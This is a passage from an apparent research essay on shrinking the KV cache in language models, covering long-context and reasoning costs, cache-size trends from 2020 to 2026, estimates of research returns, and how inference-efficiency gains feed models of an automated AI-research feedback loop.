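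Adding hardware is almost enough on its own to make prefill fast for long contexts. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) reports that Llama 3 405B reads a 128,000-token prompt in 5.85 seconds with attention spread over eight nodes, and that for long enough prompts the time halves each time the number of nodes doubles. A million-token prompt takes about 30 times as many operations, so the same eight nodes would need roughly three minutes. Llama 3 405B uses grouped-query attention, but full multi-head attention would need about the same arithmetic for prefill.

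The extra cost of full attention would have come from decoding. In the agent session above, full attention costs 6.3 times as much as grouped-query attention. One way to judge that factor is by how long a developer would have had to wait for its computing budget to grow as much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the compute used for pre-training language models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. If spending on running models had grown at the same rate, a factor of 6.3 would amount to a delay of about 14 months. Full attention costs 13 times as much as latent attention, which would amount to a delay of about 19 months. The assumed growth rate is generous, so the delays could have been longer.

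Sun makes the same point by asking whether anyone with infinite compute would "even bother with linear or sparse attention".

The evidence suggests that a cheaper KV cache made long context affordable. FlashAttention and distributed attention deserve more credit for making it possible, because without them developers would have struggled to train on long texts at all.

### Long reasoning needed less memory

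Ord dates the shift to long reasoning to September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. At the time, training models much larger than GPT-4 was producing only modest gains, so companies had a strong reason to look for other ways to use their compute.

Reasoning models needed far less than a million tokens. *MiniMax-M1* lists the maximum output in mid-2025 as 32,000 tokens for Claude 4 Opus and Qwen3-235B, 64,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and 100,000 for OpenAI's o3. In the 80-layer example, a 32,000-token chain of reasoning takes up 84 GB with full attention, 10.5 GB with grouped-query attention using eight groups, and 2.9 GB with latent attention. Eight A100s could run 5 such chains at once with full attention and 47 with grouped-query attention. Where memory is the limit, full attention would have made reasoning roughly nine times as expensive as grouped-query attention, but would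 not have prevented it.

This overhead is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, which involves so much decoding. MiniMax built M1 to reduce it. In seven of every eight layers, M1 replaces ordinary attention with Lightning Attention, whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs less than half as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many for 100,000. These counts are theoretical, and MiniMax doesn't report measured times alongside them.

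M1's whole reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 H800s, which MiniMax says cost $534,700 to rent. Attention was only one reason for the low cost. MiniMax also used a new learning method, which matched an established one in half as many steps when the company tested both on a different model.

With ordinary attention, the run might have cost about $1.8 million. This rough estimate assumes that generation took 80% of the GPU time, as in several of the systems described in the previous section, and that ordinary attention would have made generation four times slower, which is about the largest difference that MiniMax's operation counts suggest. That amount matters to a small laboratory, but leading AI companies could easily have paid it.

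MiniMax trained one version of M1 with a limit of 40,000 tokens per answer, then trained it further to get a version with a limit of 80,000. The second version scored higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (86.0%, up from 83.3%), the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond (70.0%, up from 69.2%) and logic puzzles (86.8%, up from 80.1%), but lower on a test of retail customer service (63.5%, down from 67.8%). Doubling the limit helped somewhat, though the gains partly reflect the additional training.

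MiniMax's next model, M2, is the clearest counterexample. It uses grouped-query attention with 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads in every layer. M2.7, the latest checkpoint, scored 94.2% on AIME 2026 and 89.8% on GPQA-Diamond, where M1 scored 70.0%. Better training data and more reinforcement learning probably explain most of that improvement, but M2.7 shows that strong reasoning doesn't require a smaller cache than grouped-query attention provides. If M2's heads have a dimension of 128, its cache takes 254 KB per token, or 49 GB for a full context of 192,000 tokens, which fits on a single A100.

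The designs that use the least memory may also make models worse at using what they have written. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared models on agentic tasks and found that full-attention layers generally attended further back than linear-attention layers. The same was true within a single model, Qwen3-Next, in which every fourth layer has full attention. These attention patterns don't show how many tasks the models would fail as a result.

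Grouped-query attention therefore made long reasoning affordable, or at least much cheaper than it would have been with full attention. The evidence shows only that later designs made it somewhat cheaper at the lengths that reasoning models used in 2025.

### What a smaller cache buys within a fixed budget

Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, tested directly whether a smaller cache leads to better answers. They taught trained models to delete cache entries. As each token arrives, each key-value head predicts whether that token's entry can be deleted. If so, the entry is deleted after another 256 tokens, which gives the model time to carry useful information over into later tokens. In the team's tests, models performed much worse when they deleted entries immediately.

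The models learned this by imitating their original versions while a penalty pushed them towards a target amount of compression. Training a model to compress its cache eightfold took only about 700 steps.

The team measured budgets in cache reads, the total number of entries the model reads across all steps. Without compression, a chain of n tokens needs about n²/2 reads. Compressing the cache by a factor of c divides this by c, so the same budget allows c times as many chains, or one chain √c times as long. With eightfold compression, a budget that previously allowed one chain of 32,000 tokens allows eight such chains or one of about 90,000 tokens.

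The researchers tried many combinations of chain length, number of chains and compression, and compared the best scores at each budget. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Average gain, all three sizes (points) | Gain for the 32-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 11.5 | 9.1 |
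| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| MATH 500 (easier mathematics) | 2.3 | – |

The gain was small on MATH 500 because the models already did well there with small budgets. All the models used grouped-query attention, so these gains add to those from sharing keys and values.

The number of cache reads is a reasonable proxy for time in these experiments. With 256 answers generated at once and lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, reading the cache took more than 80% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and more than 90% in the smallest one. The same compression would give a smaller speedup in a service with small batches or short answers.

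These gains are large, but they were measured at an equal budget. When Łańcucki and colleagues compared models at the same length and number of chains, fourfold compression left accuracy mostly unchanged and eightfold compression lowered it by about 3.5 points. An operator with eight times the budget could therefore run the original model with the same settings and usually do as well or slightly better. The experiments are good evidence that compression lets a fixed budget support longer and broader reasoning, but they give little support to the claim that nothing else could have made such reasoning possible.

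In one paper, however, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better with a compressed cache. On a test of following variable assignments through a long text, it scored 55.8% with its full cache and 69.2% after threefold compression. The paper's speculative explanation is that attending to everything in a long text can blur the information a model needs. If that were also true of large models, compression would offer a benefit that extra hardware cannot, but a result from one small model is weak evidence that it is.

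### Agents with million-token contexts

DeepSeek's claims for its 2026 models are about cost. *DeepSeek-V4* says that fewer operations and a smaller cache make long tasks and longer reasoning "more feasible". *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the cache as a limit on serving throughput and deployment cost, because agents constantly store and reload their contexts. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs on par with leading closed models on several agent tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, but these scores don't show how much a million-token context contributed. MiniMax-M2.7 scored well on agent tests with a fifth as much context.

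Lai and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison at shorter lengths. They converted a dense grouped-query model to their block-selecting sparse attention, trained it on a further 140 billion tokens of long texts, and compared it with a dense model on two sets of tests at 128,000 tokens. The sparse model scored 45.9 and 72.1 and the dense model 46.5 and 72.0, so sparse attention preserved an ability that the dense model already had.

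Their model also shows that the cache can stop being the main limit. It has 41 layers and only four key-value heads, so by the usual formula its dense version needs 84 GB of cache for a million tokens. It activates only 6 billion parameters per token, so the arithmetic outside attention takes about 12 billion operations per token, while dense attention at a million tokens takes about 670 billion. One H800 running at half its advertised speed would need about 23 minutes for the attention in a million-token prompt. The measured 14-fold speedup in prefill would cut this to under two minutes. The sparse model keeps the entire cache, so all of this saving comes from doing less arithmetic.

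An operator could get the same reduction in waiting time by spreading the dense model over 14 GPUs, at 14 times the cost per prompt. This is the strongest case that the savings made long context affordable, because the operator of an agent that reads new material all day would pay the higher cost repeatedly.

### Why one multiplier describes an enabling gain badly

An efficiency multiplier compares the cost of the same result before and after an invention. It works poorly when hardly anyone would have paid the old price. For example, the agent session costs $76 with full attention and $12 with grouped-query attention. A customer willing to spend $1,000 gets 13 sessions with full attention and 82 with grouped-query attention, about six times as many. For a customer willing to spend $50, the number of sessions rises from zero to four, and no finite multiplier describes that change.

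The multiplier also depends on the length of the text. In the 80-layer example on A100s, grouped-query attention generates a token about 1.2 times as fast as full attention when the context is 100 tokens, 6.3 times as fast at 10,000 tokens, and 7.6 times as fast at a million. Somebody who measured the gain on the short questions of 2020 would have found almost none. The measured gain has risen since then because tasks got longer, not because the design improved.

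The smaller KV cache also caused some of the rise in its own value. Once long contexts became cheaper, developers trained models on longer texts and built agents that fill long contexts, and these uses made a small cache more valuable. An estimate that fixes the mix of tasks in advance omits this effect. An estimate that uses today's mix includes it, but also credits the smaller cache with demand that would have existed anyway.

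Dividing the credit among inventions is harder still. A useful million-token context needed a way to train without storing the full table of attention scores, a way to extend positions, long training texts and enough memory to serve the model. If a model can't do the task without all four, a forecaster who removes them one at a time will credit the entire gain to each. Multiplying those gains together would count the same ability four times. Reporting the cost of a task at several context lengths each year, with all the methods in use at the time, would be more accurate.

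## Successive KV-cache reductions as a test of diminishing returns

If researchers were using up the good ideas for shrinking the KV cache, each further cut should have taken more work than the last. The cache is convenient for studying this fishing-out effect because developers publish the dimensions of their open models. Anyone can use these to calculate how many bytes a model stores per token and track the change from year to year.

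### Cache size per token, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers with 96 heads of dimension 128. With full attention and two bytes per number, a model of that size needs 2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 = 4,718,592 bytes of KV cache per token. GPT-3 itself could have stored less with a careful implementation, because alternate layers attended only to nearby tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, which gives 327,680 bytes per token. *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (Denneman, 2026) gives the same figure for Llama 3.1 70B, whose attention has the same dimensions.

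*LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of open models, lists cache sizes calculated from the models' configuration files. DeepSeek-V3 stores 61 × (512 + 64) = 35,136 numbers per token, or 70,272 bytes. V4-Flash has 21 layers that merge four tokens into an entry and 20 that merge 128, so it stores 21 × 640/4 + 20 × 512/128 = 3,440 numbers per token, or 6,880 bytes. V4.1-Flash stores 1,600 numbers, or 3,200 bytes.

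In practice the two newest models use fewer than two bytes per number, so the table gives each size twice. The older models are assumed to have stored two bytes per number.

| Model | Release | Bytes per token, two bytes per number | Bytes per token as stored | Yearly reduction since previous row, two bytes | Yearly reduction, as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 size, full attention | May 2020 | 4,718,592 | 4,718,592 | – | – |
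| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 327,680 | 327,680 | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 70,272 | 70,272 | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 6,880 | about 3,450 | 5.8× | 9.7× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3,200 | 890 | 7.5× | 35× |

The comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* roughly agrees, since 7% of V3.2's cache would be about 6,000 bytes for V4-Flash.

Over the whole period the cache shrank by a factor of 3.2 a year at constant precision and 3.9 a year as stored. The decline has sped up, and over the 20 months from V3 to V4.1-Flash the cache shrank 6-fold a year at constant precision and 13-fold as stored. These figures are a better measure of the recent pace than the 35-fold rate in the last row, which covers less than five months. In the first year of those 20 months the DeepSeek cache grew, because the indexer keys in V3.2 made it 22% larger than V3's.

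*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* contains a similar series showing a 437-fold reduction since the company's first model. That implies the first model's cache was 389 KB, the size of a grouped-query cache with 95 layers and eight key-value heads. DeepSeek released that model in November 2023, so the company's caches shrank about ninefold a year.

### From a falling series to a value of r

A falling series doesn't by itself show that ideas are still easy to find. The density of computer chips also kept doubling on a regular schedule, but only because the number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold. A test for fishing out needs a series for output, a series for research effort, and the ratio of their growth rates. If output grows by a factor a each year and cumulative effort by a factor e, then

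r = log a / log e

Here, output means the number of context tokens that fit in a given amount of memory. This number doubles when the cache per token halves.

Research effort is hard to measure because companies don't publish how many people or chips they assign to the KV cache. An estimate has to rely on a proxy, such as the number of published methods. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) classifies more than thirty systems for managing the cache. If there was one such system in mid-2023, when vLLM appeared, the cumulative count has grown about threefold a year. Total effort has probably grown more slowly, since surveys find recent work more easily than old work, and research on attention began well before 2023. In a conference talk in April, Raschka (2026) described reducing the size of the KV cache as the main focus across more than fifty recent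 models, which is looser evidence that effort is rising.

A reasonable guess is that cumulative effort has doubled every year, with a range of 1.5-fold to threefold growth per year. With the constant-precision series, r is then 1.7, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9. The whole range is above 1, the threshold for acceleration. r would be below 1 only if cumulative effort had grown more than 1,475-fold since May 2020, which is hard to believe.

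Taken at face value, the record is strong evidence against fishing out, but the output series has several problems, most of which inflate r.

### Full attention is a flattering baseline

Shazeer published multi-query attention in November 2019, six months before GPT-3. A GPT-3-sized model with multi-query attention would have needed only 2 × 96 × 1 × 128 × 2 = 49,152 bytes of KV cache per token. Most of the drop in the first rows of the table therefore came from developers adopting an idea that already existed.

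Google adopted key-value head sharing early. PaLM, its 2022 model, had 118 layers with one key-value head of dimension 256 in each, so it stored 2 × 118 × 1 × 256 × 2 = 120,832 bytes per token, a little more than a third of what Llama 2 70B stored a year later. If PaLM replaces Llama 2 in the series, the reductions no longer accelerate steadily, because the cache shrinks about sevenfold a year until 2022, then only 1.7-fold in total until the end of 2024, and then quickly again.

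Measured from the best design known in 2019, the constant-precision cache shrank 15-fold in 6.8 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Under the same assumption about effort, r is 0.6. r is below 1 if cumulative effort has grown more than 15-fold since 2019, which is easy to believe because few people were working on the problem then.

But this baseline is too harsh. Multi-query attention made models slightly worse, and the experiments described earlier suggest that latent attention more than recovered the loss. Some of the research since 2019 therefore went into quality, which cache size doesn't measure. The newer designs may also have undetected quality losses, especially on long texts. Raschka cautions that V4's reported savings are results for the whole model, and that merging entries discards detail about individual older tokens. A fair value of r for cache size is probably between 0.6 and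 1.7.

### The newest DeepSeek models are not typical

The last three rows of the table come from one company that has made a small cache a priority. Raschka's catalogue gives cache sizes for 28 open models with more than 200 billion parameters released between May and November 2026. Their median is 93 KiB per token at two bytes per number, which is more than DeepSeek-V3's 69 KiB. Several of the 28 are closely related, but their cache sizes still range from 3 KiB for V4.1-Flash to 530 KiB for a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies.

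The catalogue's figures overstate the cache of models with sliding-window layers, because Raschka counts every token as if the model never discarded it. Google's Gemma 4 31B is listed at 850 KiB, but the ten layers that see the whole context account for only 50 KiB of that. Counting only such layers in all 28 models lowers the median to about 50 KiB. Llama 2 70B was a fairly ordinary large open model in 2023, so a rough series for typical models runs from its cache size to this median, a 6.5-fold fall in about three years, or 1.8-fold a year. With effort doubling every year, r is 0.9.

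Some developers also choose larger caches. Ouro-Thinking, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times for each token and by default keeps a separate cache for each pass. Its cache takes up 1.5 MiB per token, 4.8 times as much as Llama 2 70B's. This design uses extra memory to get more computation out of few parameters, but it would appear as a step backwards in a series that tracks only cache size.

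### A metric chosen because it improved

Choosing the KV cache as a test introduces selection bias, because it has shrunk so much that anyone looking for an example of sustained progress in 2026 would be likely to pick it. FlashAttention belongs to the same field and covers part of the same period, but its newest kernel already runs so close to its chip's peak that 16-bit attention can get at most about 1.4 times faster. If an analyst had chosen that series, fishing out would have looked obvious.

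Bytes per token is also an awkward measure when it gets close to zero. In some recent designs, most layers summarise the text in a state of fixed size, so they add nothing to the cache as the text grows. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, stores 12 KiB per token this way. Raschka's method gives xLSTM 7B, which has no attention layers, a size of zero. By this measure, xLSTM is an infinite improvement over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although it still has to store and update its state and may remember less of a long text.

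### Where the reduction came from, and how much is left

The whole reduction from the GPT-3-sized model to V4.1-Flash, as stored, is 5,300-fold. It is the product of five factors.

| Source | Change | Factor | Most that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller entries (sharing across heads, low rank) | 24,576 → 640 numbers | 38× | No fixed limit |
| Sharing the cache between layers | 40 layers → 4 caches | 10× | 4× |
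| Lower precision | 16 bits → about 4.4 bits per number | 3.6× | 4.4× |
| Fewer layers in the model | 96 → 40 | 2.4× | Not a change to attention |
| Merging neighbouring tokens | 4 caches → 2.5 entries per token | 1.6× | No fixed limit |

Some of these ways of shrinking the cache have a hard limit. Sharing across heads reached its limit in 2019 with multi-query attention. Sharing between layers cannot go below one cache per model, and lower precision cannot go below one bit per number. Together, these last two could shrink the cache by at most another factor of about 18, which would be used up in just over a year at the pace DeepSeek has kept since V3.

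Low-rank compression and merging have no fixed limit, but they get harder as they remove more information. DeepSeek has kept a latent vector of 512 numbers since V3, and the latest models from Mistral and Meituan use the same length, so progress on the size of each entry appears to have stalled since 2024. Merging reduces the number of entries stored per token in V4-Flash from 41 to 5.4, a 7.6-fold saving, but it saves only 1.6-fold in V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek gave up most of the saving from merging when it began sharing caches between layers. Total storage still fell, but the methods can't all achieve their maximum savings at once.

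The record therefore seems to be a succession of ideas that each yielded a large gain and then little more. Cache size keeps falling as long as somebody finds a new idea in time. Part of the research behind the rapid fall in 2026 was done two years earlier, which makes it harder to match a year's output to that year's effort. DeepSeek credits a 2024 design, YOCO, as the inspiration for splitting V4.1-Flash into an encoder and a decoder, and cites work from the same year on reusing caches between layers.

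### A tenfold smaller cache can save much less than tenfold

Even an accurate series of cache sizes would overstate progress, because operators care about the cost of running the model. The table below shows the time per new token on a TPU v4 for the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter example from the background section, with only the cache size changed. It assumes that the cache stores each number in two bytes, and that the chip reads the whole cache at full speed and then spends 0.5 milliseconds on the rest of the model.

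| Cache size taken from | Cache per token | Time at 10,000 tokens of context | Time at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 size, full attention | 4,719 KB | 39.8 ms | 3,933 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | 328 KB | 3.2 ms | 274 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 1.09 ms | 59 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.9 KB | 0.56 ms | 6.2 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.2 KB | 0.53 ms | 3.2 ms |

The cache shrinks tenfold between V3 and V4-Flash, but at 10,000 tokens of context the time per token falls only by half, because reading V3's cache took about as long as running the rest of the model. V4.1-Flash then halves the cache, which saves another 5%. Measured by time per token, progress at 10,000 tokens slowed from 2.2-fold a year before Llama 2 to 1.7-fold a year between V3 and V4-Flash and 1.2-fold a year after that. Progress at a million tokens did not slow in this way, because reading the cache still takes most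 of the time.

The million-token column exaggerates the savings of the newest models, which use sparse attention and so don't read their whole cache at every step. By the DeepSeek estimates given earlier for that length, V4-Pro's cache is ten times smaller than V3.2's, but it needs only 3.7 times fewer operations per generated token. V4-Flash's cache is 14 times smaller, and it needs ten times fewer operations.

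V4.1-Flash leaves even less to gain from cheaper attention. Its operations per generated token rise by a quarter between 4,000 and a million tokens of context. A new design that removed all of that growth would cut the operations at a million tokens by just 20%.

Measurements of other methods point the same way:

- At 512,000 tokens of context, Hwang's page summaries cut the data read from the cache by a factor of roughly 10 to 23, but a complete decoding step gets only 1.8 times faster. Hwang ran this test with a single user, so loading the model's parameters took up more of each step than it would in a busy service.
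- KVTuner, a method whose abstract Hugging Face lists, stores the cache at an average of 3.25 bits per number. That is 2.5 times smaller than the 8-bit cache it was tested against, but throughput rose by at most 21%.

However, the cache can become the bottleneck again. DeepSeek reports that sparse attention cut the arithmetic for long texts so much that storing and moving the cache became the more prominent limit. Its service keeps the main part of each cache on disk for at least 72 hours. Shrinking the cache reduces disk space and loading time proportionally, even when it no longer speeds up decoding. A smaller cache also lets more users share a chip. For agents that return to the same long context many times a day, halving the cache may still cut part of the bill nearly in half.

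### The range of r

The table combines the output series with three assumptions about the growth of research effort. The series cover the whole period since 2020.

| Output series | Yearly reduction | r if effort grows 1.5× a year | r if effort grows 2× | r if effort grows 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache per token, from full attention in 2020 | 3.2× | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| The same, as stored | 3.9× | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
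| Cache per token, from multi-query attention in 2019 | 1.5× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Typical large open model, since 2023 | 1.8× | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Time per token at 10,000 tokens | 2.0× | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Time per token at 1 million tokens | 3.1× | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If effort doubles every year, r ranges from 0.6 to 2.0, which is consistent with either an accelerating or a fading feedback loop. The choice of output series changes r about as much as the assumption about effort does, so a better count of papers would not settle the question. The time series in the last two rows also start from full attention, which makes their gains look larger, and almost all of the gain at 10,000 tokens came before 2025.

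The record is evidence against a strong form of the fishing-out claim, that researchers had found most of the worthwhile ideas for shrinking the cache by 2023. DeepSeek later found ways to make the cache many times smaller and used them to train models that perform well. The record is much weaker evidence against the more common and modest claim that each doubling takes more effort than the last, because effort has also been growing and nobody knows by how much.

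The test is also weak evidence about AI software as a whole. Researchers move towards problems where they expect quick progress, so returns on a problem that has recently attracted attention will tend to look better than average. Work on the KV cache drew on research done for other purposes, such as the low-precision formats that chip makers developed for training, and the effort series leaves out this research. The feedback loop depends on returns across all AI software, and these could fall in areas such as optimisers or training data while returns on the cache stay high. Conversely, work on the cache could slow because operators no longer need it to be smaller, which would not be a sign that AI research in general was running out of ideas.

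## How inference gains enter models of the software feedback loop

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, software improves only by reducing the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so the same chips can run more of them. A smaller KV cache fits this description well. But Eth and Davidson judge whether a real loop would accelerate mostly from evidence about the compute needed to train a model, which a smaller cache hardly changes. Anyone who builds on their work has to decide how to treat gains that only make models more efficient to run.

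### Running cost in the model, training cost in the evidence

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson define software more broadly. A gain in capability counts as one doubling if it raises the output of AI systems as much as running twice as many copies would. To estimate r, they collect Epoch AI's central estimates for several kinds of software and add a rough one of their own.

| Field | Kind of efficiency | r |
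|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute for training | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Data for training | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | Running a program | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Running a program | 1.1 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | Running a program | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Running a program | about 4 |

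They give computer vision the most weight because it is closest to modern AI. The last row divides a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by yearly growth of about 7% in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise particular caution about this estimate. After allowing for improvements that these estimates miss, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

The only rows that measure running cost come from programs very unlike language models, and their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that an r above 1 for training doesn't straightforwardly imply that the loop accelerates. They rely on the expectation, mentioned in the background section, that training and inference efficiency grow at similar rates.

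Their best direct evidence is OpenAI's study of image recognition. The compute needed to run a classifier at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. The compute needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. But image recognition is an easy case because a classifier handles each image in a single pass, much as it does in training, so most changes that speed up inference or training speed up both. Unlike a language model generating text, it has no decode phase or KV cache.

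For language models, Eth and Davidson started with doubling times of 8 months for training efficiency and 3.6 months for the number of tokens a dollar buys at equal performance. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins contributed to the token figure, so they settled on about 6 months for both kinds of efficiency. If research effort doubles every year, r is 1.5 with the training figure, 2 with the 6-month figure and 3.3 with the token figure.

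More recent price data are even less precise. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, or halved every 1.2 to 3.8 months. *The Price of Progress* found a gain of about threefold a year after removing the effects of hardware and profit margins, close to the usual estimate for training. Inference and training efficiency may therefore improve at similar average rates, as Eth and Davidson expect.

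The expectation fails for individual techniques such as multi-query attention, which speeds up decoding but not training. Overtraining a smaller model makes inference more efficient but training less efficient. Any similarity between the average gains in training and inference efficiency depends on how researchers have divided their effort. An AI company that ran its own research workforce could change that division, and would probably shift effort towards reducing running costs as long as gains there were easier to find.

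### From cheaper tokens to research labour

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula to convert better models into research labour:

labour gain = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (gain in output per token)

The exponents come from the assumption that twice as many researchers do only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much useful work, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. A single researcher who thinks twice as fast does twice as much. If each token takes 1/c as much compute and each copy writes s times as fast, the same chips can run c/s times as many copies. Their labour rises by a factor of (c/s)^0.7 × s, which equals c^0.7 × s^0.3.

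DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 3.7 times fewer operations per generated token than V3.2. If cost is proportional to operations, this multiplies labour by 3.7^0.7, or 2.5, at unchanged speed and quality. If each copy also wrote twice as fast, the multiplier would be 3.1. The 0.7 exponent is a guess. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 for the same effect, which lowers the 2.5 to 2.2.

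A saving that applies only to long contexts is worth less than one that applies to all tokens, because AI researchers also do work that uses shorter contexts. The table assumes that tokens become 3.7 times cheaper in long contexts and stay the same price in shorter ones.

| Share of the AI researchers' chip time spent on long contexts | Overall cost reduction | Labour gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7× | 2.5× |
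| 75% | 2.2× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 25% | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| 10% | 1.08× | 1.05× |

The share is probably high and rising. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents working over many turns with long contexts now dominate the traffic of commercial inference services. In its coding-agent benchmark, contexts reach a million tokens, and over 95% of input tokens are already in the KV cache when the model needs them. AI researchers working in large code bases would presumably behave similarly.

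The gain also depends on how long a "long" context is. In the 80-layer example from earlier sections, replacing DeepSeek-V3's cache with V4-Flash's speeds up token production 1.9 times at 10,000 tokens of context and 9.5 times at a million. If cost falls in the same proportion, labour gains are factors of 1.6 and 4.8. Using a kernel's speedup instead of the whole service's, as in Meng and Pan's case, would cause an error of similar size.

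The formula also assumes that the company gives the freed chips to its AI researchers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, so the company would be tempted to sell the extra tokens to customers instead.

### More researchers, but no more chips for experiments

AI research uses chips to run both experiments and AI researchers. A smaller KV cache lets the same chips run more researchers but, in most cases, no more experiments. Eth and Davidson treat the need for experiments as a serious objection to the whole feedback loop. The objection applies more strongly to inference gains than to training gains, which also reduce the compute needed for test runs.

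Forethought's model includes experiments explicitly. It replaces the labour term in Jones's equation with a mixture of labour L and experiment compute C:

rate of software growth ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the level of software, α is the weight of labour, and λ and β have the same meanings as before. Forethought's median values are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. With C fixed, 3.7 times as many copies make software progress about 1.5 times as fast (3.7^0.3).

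The result depends on α. Forethought cites a survey by the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, in which AI researchers said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies weights of only about 0.22 for compute and 0.78 for labour, which would make the same copies speed up progress 1.8-fold. The form of the equation matters at least as much, because it lets labour replace experiments without limit. If each research idea needed a fixed amount of testing, the extra copies would soon add nothing.

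Fixed compute also lowers r. In the past, researchers and experiment compute grew together, so an r calculated from the number of researchers alone includes progress that the extra compute made possible. If both grew at the same rate and α is 0.5, r on fixed compute is half the measured value, so the computer vision estimate falls from 1.4 to 0.7. If compute grew faster than the workforce, the correction is larger. Forethought makes a much smaller correction, from about 4 to 3, because it argues that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew with the supply of compute, so researchers could never do many more of these experiments.

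Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection, and some suit inference gains better than others:

- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If researchers could train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher could run GPT-3-sized experiments. For a gain that affects only running cost, this helps only where the experiment generates text, as in reinforcement learning or testing a finished model. If half of experiment compute goes to generation, a 3.7-fold saving speeds up research by 1.7 instead of 1.5.
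- Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- More thought per experiment can catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run once the result is clear.
- Research can move to areas that need little compute. Attention kernels are a good example, since an engineer can time a new one on a single GPU in minutes.

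Tests on small models can miss flaws in an attention design, as MiniMax found when one design's weakness showed up only in larger models. Large numbers of AI researchers could therefore propose thousands of cache designs using little compute and still need many large training runs to find out which ones damage the model.

### Ceilings and one-off gains

Byrnes's objection that optimisations have a ceiling also applies to takeoff models. Forethought's model includes a ceiling by assuming that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates only for the first 1 − 1/r of the doublings to that limit, where r is the starting value. With the median r of 1.2, that is one-sixth of them.

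Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI systems that can automate AI research, so a sixth of the way can still be a very large gain. It reached this range by comparing the training of AI systems with human learning, then guessing how far AI could surpass the brain with better data and algorithms. The range measures how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, not how cheap a model of fixed ability could become.

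The remaining room for inference-only gains is probably much smaller, given the limits described earlier for kernels, layer sharing and lower precision. Suppose all inference-only methods together could still cut running cost 100-fold. If r for these methods starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a 2.2-fold gain; if it starts at 2, it drops below 1 after a tenfold gain.

One reply is that a ceiling applies only to a particular design, and researchers keep replacing the design, as they have with the KV cache. Forethought also cites Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, so the disagreement about ceilings extends beyond attention.

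A one-time gain in inference efficiency can still matter. Eth and Davidson describe a fading loop in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. It completes five doublings in about 300 days. If cheaper inference gave the same AI researchers 2.5 times the labour from the start, and labour were the only limit, each doubling would take 40% as long. The loop would still fade, but it would complete eight doublings in about 340 days.

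### Gains measured while compute was growing

Estimates of r come from years in which training runs grew rapidly, and some algorithms work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the effect of this growth using experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With every training run held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

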